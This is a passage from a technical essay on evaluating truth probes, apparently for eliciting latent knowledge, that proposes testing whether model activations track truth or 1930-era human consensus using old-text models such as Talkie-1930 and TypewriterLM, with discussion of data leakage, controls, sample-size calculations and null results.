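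*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports many linear probes, all perpendicular to one another, that each reach a low loss and high accuracy. This casts some doubt on the short list, but only some, because different directions can carry the same answers. Two probes that are each right on 90% of the same yes-or-no questions must agree on at least 80% of them. Burns's proposal depends on how many features give different answers where people are ignorant or wrong, and there could be far fewer of those than there are directions.

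A commenter raised the more basic problem that a simulated human could be confident exactly where its answers differ from the model's, especially if people think they have all the relevant information. In the vault example, a guard who sees an ordinary-looking diamond on the screen says that it is safe, not "I don't know". Burns agreed that people are often overconfident, but replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. The commenter accepted that this might work.

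Even then, a reading near 50/50 is hard to recognise, because it depends on the probe's offset b, which can shift with the format of the text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found such a shift between plain text and chat, so it reports gaps between scores instead of absolute values. Canavan and colleagues' probes gave fairly decisive scores even to political value judgements. People without information also often guess from similar cases, so someone who has never heard of a newly discovered bird may still be quite sure that it can fly.

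The exchange suggests two kinds of test question. Let M be the model's best estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and C the probability people would have assigned to it. A test can distinguish M from C only if they differ. When M is close to 1, C can be near 0.5 because people have no view and the sources are silent (an open question), or near 0 because people and the sources agree on the wrong answer (a shared error).

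| What the feature tracks | True answer to an open question | False claim that everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 |
| Best estimate, if the text contains enough evidence | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Best estimate, if it does not | Near 0.5 | Near 1 |
| Human consensus | Near 0.5 | Near 1 |

To test a probe on open questions, a researcher only needs to measure confidence. Testing it on shared errors also requires knowing the right answer, but it produces a much larger difference between the readings. Neither test works if the training text contains too little evidence, because the best estimate and human consensus then look the same.

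### Where such questions could come from

Four sources could supply questions of one kind or the other.

| Source | Who knows the answer | Could the training text determine it? | How the answer can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the cutoff | Anyone who follows later news | Rarely, beyond a rough probability | Misdated documents, later prefaces and footnotes |
| Unpublished measurements | The laboratory that made them | Sometimes, through known regularities | Talks, preprints and shared databases |
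| Conjectures settled against expectation | Mathematicians who have checked the proof | In principle always | Early announcements, or a test that includes only failed conjectures |
| Later science, put to an old-text model | Scientists today | Sometimes, if the old evidence was good enough | Modern editions, modern post-training, wording chosen with hindsight |

Events after the cutoff are easy to collect, but most of them can't be predicted from any earlier text. People had usually already predicted the ones that can. For example, astronomers in 1930 could calculate that a total solar eclipse would cross Europe on 11 August 1999, but Oppolzer had already listed it in a catalogue of eclipses in 1887.

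A model's written forecasts are also weak evidence of its best estimate. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks…* reports that Talkie-1930 wrote that it did not expect a second world war, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* reports that the model predicted a world war in 1936 in another user's test. If the model gave war a probability of 40%, sampling would produce both answers, so a researcher would have to measure the probability or read the activations.

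Researchers could also use unpublished measurements to test present-day models, since the science that will come after those models does not exist yet. A laboratory could measure the melting points of 300 new compounds, ask specialists to predict each one, and test a probe before publishing anything. Compounds on which the specialists had no opinion would provide open questions, and those on which they agreed but were wrong would provide shared errors. Researchers would record the specialists' beliefs directly and would not have to reconstruct them from old books.

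In mathematics, the text can settle a question completely without anyone having noticed. In 1769 Euler conjectured that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Lander and Parkin found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

which anyone in Euler's time could have checked with pen and paper. But finding these numbers takes a long search, and a network is unlikely to carry it out while reading one sentence. The choice of conjectures can also give the answers away. If a test contains only conjectures that failed, a probe that marks every conjecture as false will score 100%, so the researcher needs about as many that turned out to be true.

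Later science is the best source of errors that people once shared, but it is only useful for testing models that were not trained on it. Modern models have usually learned how each controversy ended. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters on five pairs of competing explanations, three from history and two invented. One pair was dark energy and grey dust, which astronomers had proposed to explain why distant supernovae look faint. The model had to identify which explanation in each pair was the reinterpretation. It was right 87% of the time when the prompt used the real names and 48% when the prompt replaced them, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it were recalling the episodes instead of judging them.

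With only five episodes, the result is suggestive at best. Even with the names removed, the model chose correctly between relativity and Lorentz's ether every time. It may have judged the case on its merits or recognised a famous story, and recognition is hard to rule out with a modern model.

### Old-text models and their leaks

Talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters, is the largest old-text model whose makers have described it in detail. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because works up to the end of 1930 are in the public domain in the United States.

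They also trained a "modern twin", a model with the same architecture that learned from web text instead. Talkie did worse than its twin on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy. The twin could be especially useful for testing probes. It has probably read many times that human cells contain 46 chromosomes, so if a probe can't find this fact in the twin, its failure to find it in Talkie would mean very little.

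To check the cutoff, Levine and colleagues measured how surprising Talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Luo and colleagues used a similar measure for TypewriterLM, the model with a cutoff of 1913, on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 that they took from Wikipedia. They define surprisingness in bits per byte:

BPB = −ln p(description) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

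where p is the probability that the model gives to the event's description and year. The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. For a description of 60 bytes, the difference adds up to about 22 bits, which makes the later event roughly four million times less probable. A modern Llama model showed no such rise. The rise is not purely a matter of missing facts, because descriptions of later events also use words that were rare or unknown in 1913.

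Luo and colleagues then asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. Under a lenient standard, an answer counted if it included a correct detail that was not in the question. The strict standard also required the right year.

| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, lenient | Later events, strict | Later events, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
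| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The low figures for later events can understate leakage, because these models also fail to recall most of what they were meant to learn. The better TypewriterLM recalled 20.3% of earlier events by the lenient standard. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its 0.6% recall of later events suggests that about 3% of them had leaked into its training text. This estimate is rough. The true share would be lower if some correct answers were lucky guesses, and higher if leaked events appear less often in the text than earlier ones.

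Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to serial publications, which their filter dated by the year the series began. A series on the mineral resources of the United States started in 1882, so a later volume that mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 passed the filter. An earlier version of the model even contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

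Later information also leaked into Talkie's training data, although Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic wording. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version had learned that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, and the 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books can carry modern introductions or footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Image-reading models transcribe old pages more accurately than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that these models tend to insert present-day facts.

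Passing an event test does not show that a corpus is free of text written after its cutoff date. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a 983-million-parameter model of Classical Chinese on books meant to date from before 1840. He then searched the corpus for signs of later text that his cleaning rules had not checked for. He found at least four whole books that were probably written after the cutoff, and a medical classic containing 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of his tests on the model revealed this material.

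Liu also showed that surprise reflects which sources a model was trained on rather than a cutoff date. He trained two smaller models on the same text, but added later court records and some other books to one model's training text, making it 2.7% larger. The two models' surprise at events was about equal up to the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s, when the added court records begin. The divergence came 20 years before the nominal cutoff because the original corpus contained few court records after 1820.

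For testing probes, leaks about science matter more than leaks about presidents, and a test on dated events could easily miss a modern footnote about chromosomes. Instruction tuning can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to judge Talkie's answers and another to converse with it, and they acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour in anachronistic ways. Luo and colleagues instead built TypewriterLM's training answers almost entirely from words in pre-1913 documents. The base versions, which both groups have released, are the better choice for studying pretraining.

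As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a truth probe on Talkie, TypewriterLM or any other old-text model. The tests of these two models measure what they write and the probability they assign to a text, but not whether their activations contain a truth-like feature.

### Crossing truth with belief

A test on a model trained on old text needs both true and false claims that people believed, and both true and false claims that they rejected. If it contained only the false claims they believed and the true ones they rejected, truth and belief would be perfect opposites, and the test could not measure them separately. Talkie suits the chromosome example because the belief that humans have 48 chromosomes was already widespread by 1930. The same subject can supply all four kinds of claim. The scores here are invented averages for a probe, on a scale from 0 for false to 1 for true.

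| | Believed in 1930 | Disbelieved in 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Human cells contain more than 40 chromosomes": 0.8 | "Human cells contain 46 chromosomes": 0.6 |
| False | "Human cells contain 48 chromosomes": 0.5 | "Human cells contain 30 chromosomes": 0.2 |

Suppose that each cell of the table contains 100 statements on many subjects, with these averages. The truth effect is the average score of the true statements minus that of the false ones:

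(0.8 + 0.6)/2 − (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35

The belief effect compares the columns in the same way:

(0.8 + 0.5)/2 − (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25

This probe responds to both truth and the consensus of 1930. A probe that tracked only truth would have a truth effect of 1 and a consensus effect of 0, and one that tracked only consensus would have the reverse. If individual scores vary around their cell's average with a standard deviation of 0.3, each effect has a margin of error of about 0.06, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

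A belief effect does not show that the probe reads a human simulator, because what people believed in 1930 was often good evidence and a careful best estimate would usually follow it. The truth effect is more informative. If leaks and differences in wording do not explain it, the activations contain information that consensus alone does not provide. The hardest comparison is between true statements that people disbelieved and false statements that they believed. The true statements score only 0.1 higher, with a margin of error of about 0.08, so the advantage for truth is small and uncertain.

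Researchers may prefer to report accuracy, the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly. The number of statements needed to tell an accuracy of p from 50% is about

n = [1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

for a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An accuracy of 60% requires about 194 statements, so the 200 in the two conflicting cells are just enough. Detecting 55% would take about 783. On these statements a consensus probe would score close to 0%, so 50% could mean that the probe is guessing or that truth and belief pull on it equally. The other two cells help to decide, because a guessing probe would fail on those as well.

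The formula also assumes that the statements are independent. If the 200 come in groups of four on the same subject, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they carry only as much information as

200 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80

independent statements. That is enough to detect an accuracy of about 65%, but not 60%.

Old-text models also make it hard to decide what "believed" means. Talkie's text covers about a century, and the consensus in 1850 differed from that in 1930. *Chronologic* found that Talkie was only modestly good at matching a particular decade's style, and noted that a cutoff does not guarantee that a model can distinguish between earlier periods. A probe might therefore track what most writers across the whole century thought. Researchers should exclude claims whose standing changed during that time, such as the existence of the ether, or analyse them separately.

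### Controls

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the probe tracks how probable a statement is as text. Researchers can measure each statement's probability under the same model and compare statements that are equally probable. But people write what they believe, so belief is one reason a statement is probable, and removing every difference in probability would also remove part of the belief effect. It is therefore better to report the effects with and without the adjustment. It is also better to include negated statements, because Marks and Tegmark found that true ones can be less probable than false ones.

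Hindsight can create a truth effect in a subtler way. True claims that most experts rejected in 1930 usually had some defenders, as continental drift had Wegener from 1912, since otherwise nobody would have written about them. False claims that a researcher has just made up had none. A probe that tracked whether anyone had argued for a claim would score continental drift higher than the invented claims, and would appear to track truth. The false and rejected claims should therefore include some that serious people once defended, such as N-rays, a form of radiation that Blondlot announced in 1903 and that other physicists could not reproduce.

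Each subject should contribute to all four cells where possible, as the chromosome statements do. If most of the rejected truths came from physics and most of the accepted errors from medicine, a probe could separate them by subject. Differences in wording can create the same problem. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a useful check, in which a researcher trains a second classifier on the same statements as the probe but gives it only short sequences of words and no access to the model. This classifier's score on the test statements shows how well they can be classified by wording alone.

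On most of the collections of true and false statements in the paper, a classifier that used only wording did about as well as guessing. But wording could still mislead it when the training and test statements came from different collections. When trained on claims that one number is larger than another and tested on claims that one is smaller, it got every answer wrong, presumably because it had learned which numbers should come first. Published probes on the same task had scored 7% on a Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters and 55% on one with 70 billion. Without the wording check, the 7% score might suggest that the probe had detected truth but swapped the labels.

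Negation creates another trap. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a method by Bürger to deal with it, in which a statement's activation has the form

h = μ + τ·g + τ·s·q

Here μ is the average activation for the subject, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g encodes truth in general, and q encodes a part that reverses under negation. A probe trained only on ordinary statements will learn g + q. If g and q are perpendicular, its output on a negated statement is τ(|g|² − |q|²), which has the wrong sign whenever q is longer than g. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can use g alone.

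*Social Priors* fitted this direction once, on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and applied it without refitting to copies of the model that had been further trained to accept different descriptions of the world. Negating a claim should lower its score if the claim belongs to the world that the copy accepts, and raise it if the claim belongs to a world that the copy rejects. This held in all 12 cases that the study could test. The main comparison used only one claim per world, in five wordings, so the study added nine separate facts for each world. An old-text test should also use several separate facts, because rewording the claim that cells contain 46 chromosomes doesn't add a new claim.

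If researchers train the probe on later science with modern labels, it could learn the answers from those labels. They should instead train it on statements that experts in 1930 and experts today agree on, about subjects that do not appear in the test. These labels don't distinguish truth from consensus, so any difference in the test has to come from how the model encodes the two.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) treats the choice of layer and token as a key question for any truth probe. Researchers should settle both, and the probe's threshold, before looking at the test results. If 40 layers were tried and none carried a signal, about two would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. Using the test labels to choose which end of the probe's scale means "true" also inflates the score. With 194 statements, that choice alone would raise the average accuracy of a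 probe at chance from 50% to about 53%. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* therefore recommends comparing a probe with random directions instead of with 50%.

Finally, researchers need to estimate how much leakage would produce a positive result. If a probe gets the leaked statements right and guesses on the rest, leaks on 20% of the conflicting statements would give it an accuracy of 60%. If it instead follows the consensus of 1930 on the rest, it would need leaks on 60% to reach the same accuracy. Both leakage rates are far above the 3% suggested by TypewriterLM's recall of later events. But the rate could be higher among the test statements, because researchers are most likely to choose famous discoveries, which are also the most likely to appear in modern footnotes.

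### Why a null result is hard to interpret

Suppose a probe on Talkie scores "48 chromosomes" above "46 chromosomes" and shows no truth effect on similar statements. This could mean the model represents only what people believed. It could also mean the model lacks the knowledge, does not use it when it processes the sentence, or encodes the result in a form the probe cannot read.

Today's old-text models may well lack knowledge. On the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, TypewriterLM's base version scored 27.9% and Talkie scored 35.6%. Guessing would score about 25%, and a modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 51.6%. Some of the difference comes from the questions' modern subjects and language, but poor transcription also holds the old-text models back. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine-read scans was only 30% as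 efficient as training on text transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

The choice of questions makes this worse. People often agree on a wrong answer because the available evidence points to it, so a test made of shared errors will include many questions on which the text is misleading. To reduce this problem, researchers could ask historians of science who have not seen any probe readings to mark the questions on which the evidence already favoured the right answer.

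The model may instead have the evidence but fail to combine it. When it processes "human cells contain 46 chromosomes", it may not retrieve Painter's remark about his best cells and combine it with what other biologists wrote about miscounting. A researcher could place those passages before the sentence and see whether the probe's reading moves towards 46. Probe readings can follow whatever the preceding text presents as established, so the researcher would also need to test equally confident passages that support 48. If the evidence for 46 moves the reading much more, the model can probably use such evidence but does not do so unless the text supplies it.

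The remaining explanation concerns the probe. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a full linear probe with a single truth direction in small language models. The gap between them was wider when the model could not produce a larger share of the facts. A single fixed direction may therefore miss the most where the model's knowledge is weakest, which is where an old-text test would use it. Model size may matter too. The online discussion *how well do truth probes generalise* reports that, across three Llama-2 models, truth probes carried over to new kinds of statement better in larger models. It suggests that small models represent more superficial properties of a text, so a probe may succeed on one collection and fail on the next.

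Comparisons within the test can narrow down these explanations. If the probe cannot separate accepted truths from rejected falsehoods, it has not found a truth-like feature in Talkie. If it can do this but cannot identify correct sums of large numbers that nobody has written down, the model may be too weak to go beyond its sources even in arithmetic. If the same method does not find modern answers in Talkie's twin, the method is probably at fault.

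These checks make a null result more informative, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher thinks it 50% likely that models like Talkie form best estimates that go beyond consensus. Even if they do, the test can work only if the model has the relevant knowledge, uses it on the sentence and encodes it in a form the probe can read. If each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding, all three hold only 12.5% of the time. With an 80% chance of a positive result when they hold and a 5% chance otherwise, a null result should lower the researcher's estimate from 50% to about 47%. If the checks had raised the chance of each condition to 90%, the same null result would lower it to about 30%.
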